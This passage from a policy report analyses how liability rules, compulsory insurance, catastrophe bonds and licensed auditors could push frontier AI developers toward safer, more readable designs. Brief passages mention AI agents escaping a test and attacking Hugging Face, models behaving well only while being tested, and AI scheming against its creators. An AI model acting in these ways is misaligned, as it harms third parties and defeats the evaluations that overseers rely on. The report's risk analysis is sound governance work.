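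The carmakers were less willing to record the extra data that investigators wanted. A study for NHTSA found that five seconds of data missed the start of the driver's steering in 80 per cent of rear-end crashes and 88 per cent of crashes in which a car left the road. Congress had ordered NHTSA to set a suitable recording time, and in 2024 the agency required cars built from September 2027 to record 20 seconds of data, with ten readings a second instead of two. The carmakers objected that this would need more memory and backup power.

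NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) delays the requirement for longer recordings and phases it in between September 2028 and September 2031. The agency estimates that this will save the industry $36 million to $90 million. If manufacturers build 15 million of these cars a year, the delay spares the equivalent of 37.5 million cars, so the saving is roughly $1 to $2.40 per car. Yet the carmakers' association had warned that the original deadline might force some companies to switch their recorders off. Safety campaigners replied that the update needed only a little more memory and minor software changes. Carmakers had voluntarily kept a shorter record because it was useful to them and cost pennies, but Congress had to pass a law to get the longer one that investigators needed.

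### Insurers of nuclear plants, fuel tanks and drivers

Insurers act most like regulators in the nuclear industry. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, covers power plants' liability to the public. Its engineers inspect the plants, and its *engineering rating factor* raises or lowers each plant's premium based on how its safety performance compares with other plants'.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, covers damage to its members' plants and the cost of replacing their electricity during a long shutdown. Nuclear plant operators founded it in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident. They had just created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect and grade each member's plant. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums.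 An operator with a bad grade therefore pays more, and the other operators have a reason to press it to improve because they would share the cost of an accident. Much of this pressure comes from the risk to the operators' own property, not from the threat of lawsuits.

Nuclear insurers also priced a rare risk surprisingly well. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that in the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once every 400 reactor-years, while the latest government estimate was once every 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that is the difference between one serious incident every four years and one every 200 years. The insurers' estimate turned out to be the right order of magnitude.

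Critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have since fallen more than tenfold, while each plant produces more electricity. Trout gives insurers a good share of the credit. But the federal regulator tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and INPO began its inspections around the same time. There were no uninsured plants for comparison, so nobody can separate the insurers' effect from the other two. Nearly all the American reactors now running were ordered before the accident, so insurers have mostly influenced how operators run and maintain existing plants.

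Underground fuel tanks are a better comparison. Leaking tanks at petrol stations can contaminate drinking water, and federal rules require tank owners to show they can pay for a clean-up. Many states set up public funds that covered owners without charging more for tanks likely to leak. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in the 1990s, which left owners to buy private insurance, while neighbouring states kept their funds. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) uses this difference to study leaks over 14 years.

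A study found that switching to private insurance reduced tank leaks by more than 20 per cent, or over 3,000 leaks in one state over eight years. Private insurers charged more for leak-prone tanks, which gave owners a reason to close or replace them before they failed. This is the clearest evidence that risk-based pricing can change the equipment people use. Insurers could set prices using facts such as a tank's age and construction, without inventing a better tank or studying its inner workings.

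Car insurers can measure behaviour in much the same way. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a large American insurer that offered drivers a chance at a discount if they let it track their driving for a limited period. The drivers who signed up were already safer than average, which would make the programme look more effective than it was. But their expected claims also fell by about 30 per cent while the insurer was tracking them.

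The drivers changed how they drove, and their cars stayed the same apart from the tracking device. An AI insurer could similarly offer a discount to a developer that shared its logs. The developer might then supervise its agents more carefully without changing how it trained them.

Older insurers sometimes influenced equipment at an earlier stage. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, insured boilers and inspected them regularly. Fire insurers helped fund Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s. Manufacturers that wanted its approval had to design products that would pass its tests. According to Trout, fire insurers in 18th-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build in brick.

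### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have had a much harder time. For years they relied on long annual questionnaires where companies described their own security. Two companies could both write that they backed up their data when only one had ever tested whether it could restore the backup. Attackers also changed their methods, so a safeguard that prevented many losses one year might prevent few the next. And insurers often learned little from a breach because, as Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found, lawyers kept the investigators' findings from them.

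An insurer that cannot easily tell which safeguards reduce claims has little basis for offering discounts for them. Trout points out that cyber insurance is still profitable overall, even when insurers rely on crude measures such as a company's size. But two hospitals of the same size would then pay the same premium even if one had excellent security and the other had almost none.

Insurers have improved since then. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, often with help from the cloud companies that host them. They have also agreed on a few safeguards that customers must have, including multi-factor authentication and software that watches each computer for signs of an attack. These safeguards suit insurers because they work against many kinds of attack and an outsider can check whether a company has them.

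A company can add both safeguards without rebuilding the software they protect. Cyber insurers usually cover the companies that use insecure software, so they have less influence over the companies that write it. Insurers of businesses that use AI would have the same problem. They could require a hospital to keep people out of the cart's way, but the hospital can't change how the cart's network balances speed and caution.

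### When insurers reduce harm

Insurance makes people safer overall only if the insurer's loss prevention outweighs the moral hazard its cover creates. Trout calls this overall gain in safety a net regulatory effect. He expects it less often for small risks and for products that injure their own buyers, whose makers already have a reason to be careful because buyers who learn of the danger will go elsewhere. Insurers can help more with catastrophes that hurt third parties.

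The successful insurers could all measure their customers' precautions. They could inspect a reactor, check the age of a tank or record how hard a driver braked. Having few policyholders helps when measurement is expensive. American Nuclear Insurers can send engineers to every plant because there are only a few dozen sites. But insurers of fuel tanks dealt with thousands of small businesses and still reduced leaks, because finding out what kind of tank each one had took very little work. Cyber insurers had the worst combination of many customers and precautions that were difficult to measure.

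The structure of the insurance market affects whether insurers pay for prevention, because prevention often benefits people outside the policy. Trout uses the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects its neighbours. Suppose a fireproof roof costs $6,000 and would reduce expected fire damage by $4,000 at the house and by $5,000 in the rest of the street. An insurer that covered the house and a tenth of the rest of the street would save only $4,500 in claims, so it wouldn't pay for the roof. An insurer that covered the whole street would save $9,000, so it could profitably pay for the roof.

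The same is true of safety research, which also benefits a company's competitors. A mutual or a single insurer for the whole industry would gain from research that made every member safer. A mutual is owned by the companies it has to discipline, so it won't necessarily be strict. Trout argues that it can still be independent enough if no single member controls the board.

Insurers also do better at preventing harm when the law is stable and clear about who pays. In the 1910s, American states made employers responsible for injuries at work, whether or not a worker could prove fault. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and Trout reports that injury rates fell by 50 per cent between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working conditions were changing for other reasons too, so insurers didn't cause the whole decline. But while an insurer that covers negligence can also save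 money by hiring better lawyers, these insurers had little to gain from arguing over fault, and the surest way to reduce claims was to prevent injuries.

These conditions help only while insurers stay in the market, and insurers, like the suppliers of implant materials, can reduce their own risk by leaving. After paying $32.5 billion for the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers quickly limited their cover for terrorism or stopped selling it. Some construction projects stopped because banks would not lend without insurance, and the government had to step in.

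Frontier AI has few developers, so an insurer could afford to examine each one closely. The other conditions are harder to meet. A developer may replace its leading model within months, whereas a tank stays much the same for decades, and American courts haven't yet settled which liability rules apply. Trout thinks AI insurers have one advantage over nuclear insurers, which is that they can attack a working system in tests, at little cost, to see how it fails. Those tests would give them something to measure even if nobody could read the model's objective.

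### Core designs and add-ons

The cases in the table differ in how deeply the product changed. Publicity and customer demand drove some of the changes more than liability or insurance did.

| Case | What changed | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Houses in Philadelphia | Owners built in brick | Core design |
| CT scanners | Makers added dose alerts and offered a new way of computing images | Add-ons and core design |
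| Fuel tanks | Owners closed or replaced leak-prone tanks | Core equipment |
| Car event data recorders | Makers saved data that the airbag's computer already had | Add-on |
| Company computer networks | Users had to prove their identity in a second way | Add-on |
| Nuclear plants | Operators ran and maintained their plants more carefully | Operating practice |
| Monitored drivers | People drove more safely while an insurer tracked them | Operating practice |
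| Medical implants | Suppliers withdrew, and firms patented fewer implants | No redesign |

In all three cases where the core design changed, a safer version already existed. Builders had used brick for centuries, tank owners could buy better tanks, and engineers had known about iterative reconstruction for more than 30 years. People switched to a slower or more expensive alternative because of premiums or bad publicity. A hospital could similarly choose between a planner and a trained network, but no readable frontier model is available for a company that wants one.

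The safer versions also reduced the loss itself. Brick doesn't burn, and a newer tank is less likely to leak, so an insurer didn't need anyone to explain why the old tank had failed. Of these changes, the car's recorder and the scanner's dose record were the most useful for finding out afterwards what had happened. Both were cheap additions to a machine that otherwise worked as before.

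## Proposals to require frontier AI developers to carry insurance

The law requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance, so they could not avoid the inspections and surcharges that came with it. Frontier AI developers can operate uninsured. A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one, and its victims bear whatever it cannot pay (University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs, 2025). Several proposals would require these developers to carry insurance, and most borrow from nuclear law.

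### The Price-Anderson Act

In the early days of nuclear power, no insurer would cover a plant, according to Trout. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which set up two layers of coverage. The operator of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of liability insurance, which it gets from American Nuclear Insurers. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors owe a *retrospective assessment* of up to about $166 million per reactor, whoever caused the accident. With about 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion. The Act caps liability at that total, and Congress would have to decide who pays the rest.

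A nuclear plant operator's insurance pays even if a supplier caused the accident, and after a serious release of radiation, victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. Insurers can therefore focus on how a plant might fail instead of predicting whom a court will blame.

Weil suggests a similar assessment for AI, so that every frontier developer would owe a share if any of them caused a catastrophe. Suppose five developers each have $5 billion in assets, and a $200 billion catastrophe at any one of them would cost all five everything they have. In Ramakrishnan's example, moving from the basic safety regime to the advanced one costs $40 million and halves a 1 per cent risk. A developer acting alone saves only $25 million in expected losses, so it would not upgrade. With shared liability, the upgrade also saves each of its four rivals $25 million, so they would gain by pressing the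 developer to upgrade, or even by helping to pay. They would not pay for the comprehensive regime, which costs another $150 million and saves the five firms only $100 million in total. Shared liability also means that a careless rival could bankrupt a careful developer.

### Who would insure, and for how much

Weil published a plan for compulsory insurance in July 2026. Trout favours a narrow mandate and thinks a broad one would achieve little. Reti and Weil instead propose selling part of the risk to investors (*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, AI Frontiers, 2026).

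| | Weil's plan | Trout's narrow mandate | Trout's broad mandate | Catastrophe bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must insure? | Frontier developers | The few developers at the very frontier | Many developers, and businesses that deploy AI | Frontier developers, by choice or as a condition of a licence |
| Against what? | Legal claims for harm to others | Named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure | Many kinds of harm, including small and frequent ones | Catastrophes defined in the bond |
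| For how much? | A minimum set by the government | About $2 billion or more | About $100 million | $350–500 million across the industry at first |
| With whom? | Insurers that also check safety | A mutual or a joint pool, but no captives | Almost any insurer, including a captive | Investors |
| Who pays beyond the limit? | The developer, then perhaps its rivals and the government | The developer, then perhaps the government | The company, as far as it can | The developer, as far as it can |

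Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, while the insurers hired experts to examine each developer. The government would therefore not have to decide which AI models are safe. A policy would last a year and cover the developer's whole operation. Ordinary updates would need no new contract, but the insurer would do a new assessment if the developer started a new frontier training run, published a model's weights or built a system more capable than those the insurer had evaluated.

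Weil concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect the worst catastrophes. An insurer with $10 billion in capital loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $1 trillion, so it is judgment-proof too. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of extreme risks. Congress could also add a backstop like the one for terrorism, in which the government shares the cost of extreme attacks and caps total payouts at $100 billion a year.

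He also argues that the precautions that prevent insurable accidents, such as stronger containment and closer monitoring of agents, reduce uninsurable risks too. This is plausible for a model that escapes from a badly secured test, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. It is less convincing for a model whose goals cause serious harm only once it has more power than it had in any earlier accident. The premium would least reflect the value of a readable objective in that case, where it would be most useful.

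Trout expects that, under the broad mandate, several insurers would compete to sell small policies and learn about the risk mostly by waiting for claims. They would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. The largest technology companies would use their own captive insurers, which would do little to restrain them.

Under the narrow mandate, an insurer could lose $2 billion on one event and could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, so it would have to study beforehand how such events might happen. Trout would accept only insurers with a high rating for financial strength. He doubts that ordinary insurers would sell this much cover, so he wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, which could borrow engineers from its members. If the developers failed to agree, the government could make insurers set up a *joint underwriting association*, a shared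 pool for risks that the normal market won't cover. Trout expects such a pool to charge more than a mutual and probably to spend less on prevention.

Catastrophe bonds come from insurance against hurricanes and earthquakes. The AI Frontiers proposal compares a compulsory version to the liability requirements for nuclear plants. The developer sets up a separate company, which sells bonds and keeps the money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors an annual return, called the coupon. If a catastrophe defined in the contract happens, some or all of the money goes towards compensation and the investors lose it.

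The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and would want a coupon of 10 to 14 per cent, enough to cover that loss plus four to six times as much again. If five developers paid $10 million each, the $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of bonds. That is at most 0.25 per cent of the harm in Ramakrishnan's example, although the proposal suggests that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

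Part of each coupon would depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of the developer's safety practices. The AI Frontiers proposal would build the index from audits and existing tests of dangerous capabilities and alignment, so a developer could earn a good rating without a readable objective. Readability might matter more for the trigger, the condition under which investors lose their money. If the trigger is a court award of damages, someone has to prove what happened and who was responsible. If it is a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own, good logs should be enough to show that it happened. A third version would pay out once AI losses across the industry passed a certain level. Nobody would have to identify the developer at fault, which would avoid disputes but weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

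### How much cover would change a developer's choice

The developer in Ramakrishnan's example, with $5 billion in assets, chose the basic regime under strict liability because it could lose no more than those assets. If the law required it to buy $20 billion of cover at a premium equal to expected claims, the premium would be $200 million with the basic regime, $100 million with the advanced one and $20 million with the comprehensive one. Adding the cost of each regime and the expected loss of the developer's own assets gives totals of $260 million, $175 million and $225 million, so the developer would prefer the advanced regime.

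The table compares this with two other arrangements, in millions of dollars.

| Safety regime | $2bn of cover, accurate premium | $20bn of cover, accurate premium | $20bn of cover, same premium for every regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 500 | 300 |
| Basic | 80 | 260 | 260 |
| Advanced | 85 | 175 | 275 |
| Comprehensive | 207 | 225 | 405 |

In this example, Trout's suggested minimum of $2 billion of cover is not quite enough to make the developer prefer the advanced regime. The developer prefers it only if it and its insurer together stand to lose more than $8 billion, which requires more than $3 billion of cover. To prefer the comprehensive regime, the developer would need more than $32.5 billion of cover, but Trout expects that ordinary insurers won't sell much more than $500 million.

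Real premiums also include expenses and a charge for capital. If the insurer charged twice its expected claims on $20 billion of cover, the totals would be $460 million, $275 million and $245 million, and the developer would choose the comprehensive regime. But the markup has this effect only if it shrinks with the risk. An insurer covering $20 billion needs a great deal of capital whether the chance of a claim is 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, so a large part of the markup might stay the same whatever the developer did.

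If the insurer cannot tell the regimes apart and charges $200 million for all of them, the developer goes back to the basic one. Victims can collect another $20 billion, but a catastrophe is no less likely. Smaller accidents might become more common through moral hazard, unless the insurer leaves part of each loss with the developer.

The insurer doesn't have to be very accurate, though. If everyone pays the same premium, the advanced regime costs the developer $15 million more than the basic one. Any discount above $15 million would lead the developer to choose the advanced regime, even though the true difference in expected claims is $100 million.

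### Bills that create liability without insurance

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would impose strict liability on frontier AI developers but would not require them to carry insurance. It declares frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would owe damages without proof of fault for catastrophic harm, which includes at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and property damage above $1 billion in a year. The bill covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, a threshold that each state could change. It is a template for state legislatures and has no legal force.

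The bill does not require insurance. The Future of Life Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), warns that a single failure could do more harm than any insurer could absorb. That is a reason to doubt insurance would be enough, but without an insurance requirement, the bill leaves Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer under the basic regime.

The bill would partly address insolvency by letting victims collect the full amount from any one of the frontier developers that contributed to the model that caused the harm. A rich company that trained the original model might have to pay the share of a poorer one that modified it. Unlike the nuclear assessments, this rule would not charge competitors that had nothing to do with the model.

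The developers would then divide the cost according to how much each had contributed to the harm. A readable objective could be valuable here, because the original developer might recover most of the money if it could show that its model had a harmless goal and that the second company had changed it. If both rounds of training were in the same opaque network, experts would have more to dispute about each developer's contribution.

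In Congress, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer are preparing the SAFE AI Act. They released an outline in November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December (Targeted News Service). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

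Hashim and colleagues mention no insurance requirement in the draft. The sponsors do not mention one either in their announcement of the outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), where they promise safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. The bill would rely less on financial incentives than the institute's, because it would require models to meet government safety standards. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to begin again in the next one.

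Liability has other supporters in Washington. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

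A legislature could also make the opposite mistake of requiring insurance without liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticise a California report for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause. A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes, so if victims could win damages for only a tenth of the harm, an accurate premium would reflect only that tenth.

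### Licensed auditors instead of insurers

Other lawmakers have proposed that private auditors check AI developers without putting the auditors' own money at risk. They usually call these auditors *independent verification organisations*. The government would set the goals and license the auditors, and each developer would choose and pay an auditor to certify it.

The FRONTIER Act is the main federal proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced it with four other members of Congress on 23 July 2026, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The July version would have required the largest frontier developers to hire licensed auditors, who would examine the companies' risk management and report to federal officials. Weil says that linking the audits to insurance would take an amendment, so that version did not require insurance. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte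 is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three main bills before Congress, with no binding federal safety standards.

California's SB 813 would have shielded AI developers from tort liability if they met the standards of an accredited private organisation. The bill failed in 2026. That spring, Connecticut passed a law creating a multi-year pilot scheme in which the state may approve up to five auditors. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it.

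Weil compares these schemes to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies paid the agencies to rate the securities they sold, and could switch to an agency that rated more generously. Manufacturers also pay Underwriters Laboratories to certify their products, but their customers want safe products because a faulty one would hurt them. If a company's AI agent attacks someone else's computers, the company's customers may never notice a difference.

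Anthropic has proposed a rule against one form of this problem. Its draft bill would let AI companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator would still know that it might lose next year's contract if its report was harsh. The problem is becoming urgent because the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

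Insurers have more reason to be honest about accidents when they expect to pay for them, but this incentive is weaker for rare accidents. If a developer has a 1 per cent yearly risk of a catastrophe, its insurer has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe claim. An underwriter who charged too little could win customers, collect bonuses and retire before anyone found out.

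Auditors would reward readable objectives only if their standards required them. Audits are usually pass-fail, so a company that has passed gains little from doing better. A liability shield makes this worse, because the developer then saves nothing by preventing further harm. In principle, an insurer could increase a company's discount with each improvement.

### What a tax on opacity would reward

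Weil expects an insurer to charge more when it is unsure how dangerous a system is, and he thinks developers would respond by making the risk easier to assess. But the responses he lists (better evaluations, monitoring and containment) are all compatible with an end-to-end trained system.

Insurers currently lack information much more basic than a model's objective. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that insurers cannot see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether the safeguards they describe exist. A customer could answer those questions by opening its records to an inspector, without changing the model.

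Suppose an insurer adds $12 million a year to a developer's premium because it is unsure of the risk. Giving auditors access to test results and staff would cost the developer $2 million and cut the surcharge by $6 million. Live monitoring would cost $3 million and cut it by another $4 million. The developer would do both, leaving a surcharge of $2 million. A readable objective might have saved up to $12 million without these measures, but with them it can save at most $2 million, and that saving would have to cover the research and any performance penalty.

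These invented figures assume that the insurer trusts the tests. It may not, since a model that realises it is being tested can behave well just for the test. Test results might then cut the surcharge by only $1 million, leaving much more of it to be removed by a method that showed what the model was pursuing. This is the strongest reason to expect the tax to produce readable designs. Even then, the insurer might prefer containment, because an agent without access to a bank account cannot empty it, whatever its objective.

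The tax would fall on misalignment as well as opacity, and a readable system can still be misaligned. An insurer that found the multiplier of 4 in the cart's settings file would be less uncertain about the risk but would probably charge more. A developer that suspects its system has a bad objective might therefore prefer to keep the system opaque and pay extra for the insurer's uncertainty.

Competition could make a developer's risk harder to hide. Suppose three developers have yearly risks of 0.2, 1 and 1.8 per cent, and the insurer knows only the average. The safest developer gains by revealing its risk. The average for the other two then rises to 1.4 per cent, so the middle one gains by doing the same, and the insurer can work out the third developer's risk. But each developer needs convincing evidence to show the insurer. The makers of hospital carts could show their settings files, while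 frontier developers would have to rely on test results and records, because none of them has a readable model.

### Whether insurers could judge AI developers

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would learn enough to offer these discounts. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance, hoping that insurers would find out which precautions worked and reward companies for using them. The market grew, but insurers mostly did not offer the discounts. Schwarcz and Wolff recount that in 2019 and 2020, an unexpected wave of ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's files until the victim pays, led insurers to double or triple many premiums.

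AI insurers might have even less data to learn from. If criminals use an AI model to write malicious software, neither the victim nor its insurer may find out that AI was involved, so the loss won't appear in anyone's data on AI. Brokers and customers also press insurers to keep inspections light, and an insurer that insists on a thorough one may lose the customer. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers could build good models of self-driving car crashes, which are frequent and visible. For most other AI risks, Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests from the start.

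Trout replies that a government agency would lack the same information, because most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. A mutual could borrow some of those people. He also expects AI to be easier to study than cybercrime because AI insurers would face fewer clever opponents, at least where AI systems "aren't scheming against their creators". A model that behaves differently during tests would be such an opponent.

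His most practical answer is that an insurer can refuse to cover a developer that lacks certain precautions, even if it cannot calculate how much each precaution reduces the risk. In the example, the insurer could require the advanced regime and charge every customer $100 million. A developer that had to buy insurance would then adopt the regime at a total cost of $175 million, as it did with accurate prices.

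Requiring a precaution works only if the insurer picks a useful one and can check that the developer is using it. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that cyber insurers often struggled with both. An insurer could easily require the hospital cart's maker to use a readable objective and check that it had. Frontier developers could not meet that requirement today, so an insurer could not sell them coverage on that condition.

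Trout argues that even crude premiums, based on the scale of a company's operations, would discourage it from deploying too fast. But a company would pay the same premium for a readable model as for an unreadable one with the same number of customers.

Trout finds that insurers have priced uncertain risks fairly well once they knew about them, but that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic caught them unprepared. He would therefore require AI insurers to search systematically for new threats. Reading an AI system's objective could help, because it might expose a dangerous incentive that no one had thought to test for. Schwarcz and Wolff's objections are weaker here, since the insurer would not need past claims to see the problem.

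Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, and cite the growth of American cyber insurance into a $16.5 billion business. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that companies bought this cyber insurance without becoming much safer.

### When a higher standard costs the insurer money

Even an insurer that understood AI well might not want its customers to become as safe as possible. In negligence cases, courts often compare a company's conduct with the usual practice in its industry. Trout points out that a single insurer for the whole industry can therefore limit its claims by making every customer meet the existing standard while keeping that standard low. The insurer may have little interest in research that would raise the standard, and might even oppose a customer's attempt to raise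 it.

Suppose a mutual insurer covers five developers, each with a 1 per cent yearly risk of causing $10 billion in harm. Because all five follow existing practice, victims win only 30 per cent of negligence cases. If a developer adopted a readable design, that developer's risk would halve. If one developer does so and courts begin to expect it of everyone, victims win 70 per cent of cases against the other four. The table shows the mutual's expected claims.

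| Developers with the readable design | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| None | $150 million | $500 million |
| One | $295 million | $450 million |
| All five | $75 million | $250 million |

Under negligence, the first developer to adopt the design nearly doubles the mutual's expected claims. The mutual would prefer all five developers to switch together, and it could make that a condition of cover if the design were easy to copy. If the others needed several years to catch up, the mutual would have a reason to discourage the first developer from adopting it, and the other four, as part-owners, might agree.

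Trout adds that an insurer might still welcome a gradual rise in standards if it made losses smaller or more predictable, especially if the law guaranteed that customers would keep buying cover. But this conflict is most likely under the monopoly he recommends, which is one reason he prefers strict liability. Under that rule, the mutual in the example saves $50 million a year as soon as the first developer switches, so it could afford to help pay for the research.

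## How large a performance penalty the savings could offset

A discount for readability matters to a developer only if it is larger than what readability costs. A developer gains from an inspectable design if:

profit lost to the performance penalty < premium saved + fall in retained expected losses − added exposure from evidence

The lost profit includes lost sales and extra spending on computing and engineers. *Retained* losses are those the developer pays itself because its insurance doesn't cover them. The added exposure is the extra damages the developer expects to pay because claimants can prove more, and it is negative if the evidence would mostly clear the developer.

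This calculation can easily count the same loss twice. Under strict liability, the planner cut the risk of a $10 million judgment from 1 to 0.8 per cent a year, which saves $20,000 in expected damages. The cart maker's policy pays half of any such judgment, so an accurate premium falls by $10,000, and so do the maker's retained losses. Adding the premium saving to the full $20,000 would give $30,000 and count the insured half twice. Likewise, if the insurer has already raised the premium because the settings file makes claims easier to win, the evidence term should include only the retained half of the added exposure.

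### Two illustrative premiums

The premium saving as a share of revenue equals the cover divided by revenue, times the premium rate, times the discount. The table shows this calculation for two invented companies.

| | Frontier developer | Specialist firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Cover | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Premium rate | 6–10% | 3% |
| Yearly premium | $120–200 million | $1.5 million |
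| Saving from a 25% discount | $30–50 million | $375,000 |
| Saving as a share of revenue | 0.3–0.5% | 0.75% |

The specialist saves a larger share of its revenue than the frontier developer, even at a lower rate, because it insures a full year's revenue and the frontier developer insures only a fifth of a year's.

The 25 per cent discount is an assumption, and the rates, which come from Trout's ranges, are also uncertain. Insurers quoted 6 to 10 per cent only for limits of up to a few hundred million dollars. Cover of $2 billion might cost much more or be unavailable. Doubling the rate would double the frontier developer's saving to between 0.6 and 1 per cent of revenue. Even a free policy would save the developer only 1.2 to 2 per cent of revenue at the original rates. The specialist's 3 per cent rate is the top of the range for technology errors and omissions cover. At the bottom of that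 range, its discount would be worth $37,500.

Lost sales cost a company less than their full value, because it also avoids the expense of serving those customers. If half of each lost dollar would have been profit, the savings would offset $60 million to $100 million in lost sales for the frontier developer, which it earns in two to four days. For the specialist, they would offset $750,000, or 1.5 per cent of its sales. If the specialist makes hospital carts and the planner slows their deliveries, the discount would cover a loss of 1 per cent of its orders but not 3 per cent.

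Real frontier developers can be much larger than the one in the table. Anthropic had $16.286 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to a report accompanying EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). At that rate, it takes in $30 million in about eight hours and $50 million in about 13. Trout expects premiums for catastrophe cover to be high but affordable for the major developers. Affordable premiums make compulsory insurance more practical, but they also mean a discount would not matter much to these developers.

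### When the developer bears most of the loss

The result changes if a catastrophe would cost far more than the policy pays. Suppose the frontier developer has a 1 per cent yearly risk of causing $50 billion of harm, and a readable design would cut that risk to 0.75 per cent. Under strict liability, the insurer pays $2 billion and the developer owes the other $48 billion. The readable design would then reduce the developer's expected yearly uninsured losses by 0.25 per cent of whatever part of the $48 billion it could pay.

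| Assets the developer could lose | Fall in retained expected losses | Total with premium saving | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $12.5 million | $43–63 million | 0.4–0.6% |
| $20 billion | $50 million | $80–100 million | 0.8–1% |
| $48 billion or more | $120 million | $150–170 million | 1.5–1.7% |

This example assumes a generous premium saving. Cutting the risk by a quarter reduces the insurer's expected claims by only $5 million, so most of the saving would have to come from a lower charge for capital and uncertainty.

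For a rich developer, the losses it must cover itself can matter more than its insurance premium. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion, though the company has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing. Trout judged in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive an extra $20 billion liability, and was surprised to conclude that insolvency was not the industry's main problem.

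Even so, the savings would be small relative to revenue. If a company with Anthropic's revenue and its $131 billion in funds faced a 1 per cent yearly risk of losing all those funds, cutting that risk by a quarter would save it about $330 million a year, or 1 per cent of revenue.

Under a negligence rule, the developer's saving depends on the evidence. Suppose victims would have a 40 per cent chance of winning against the opaque design. The developer that can pay $48 billion then gains $48 million from the lower risk, instead of $120 million. If readability raises that chance to 50 per cent, the added exposure is $36 million, and the total saving is $42 million to $62 million. If the records show serious carelessness and raise the chance to 80 per cent, the added exposure is $144 million, and the developer would lose money even if the readable design cost nothing to build. Records of good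 decisions that cut the chance to 10 per cent would instead add $108 million to the saving.

### What interpretable language models have cost so far

Researchers have measured the performance penalty for two kinds of language model they built to be easier to interpret. Neither kind has an explicit objective.

| | Weight-sparse models | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Readable up to tens of millions of nonzero parameters | 8 billion parameters |
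| Tests | 20 simple tasks in Python code | General knowledge, reasoning and mathematics |
| Benchmark gap | Researchers compared models of similar capability | Average of 51.6, against 48.2–67.3 for six similar-sized models |
| Computing | 100–1,000 times as much as an ordinary model of similar capability | Readable part adds 4% of the parameters; the similar-sized models used 2–16 times as much as Steerling |
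| What people can read | The small circuit that performs a task | Concepts, input words and training data behind an output |

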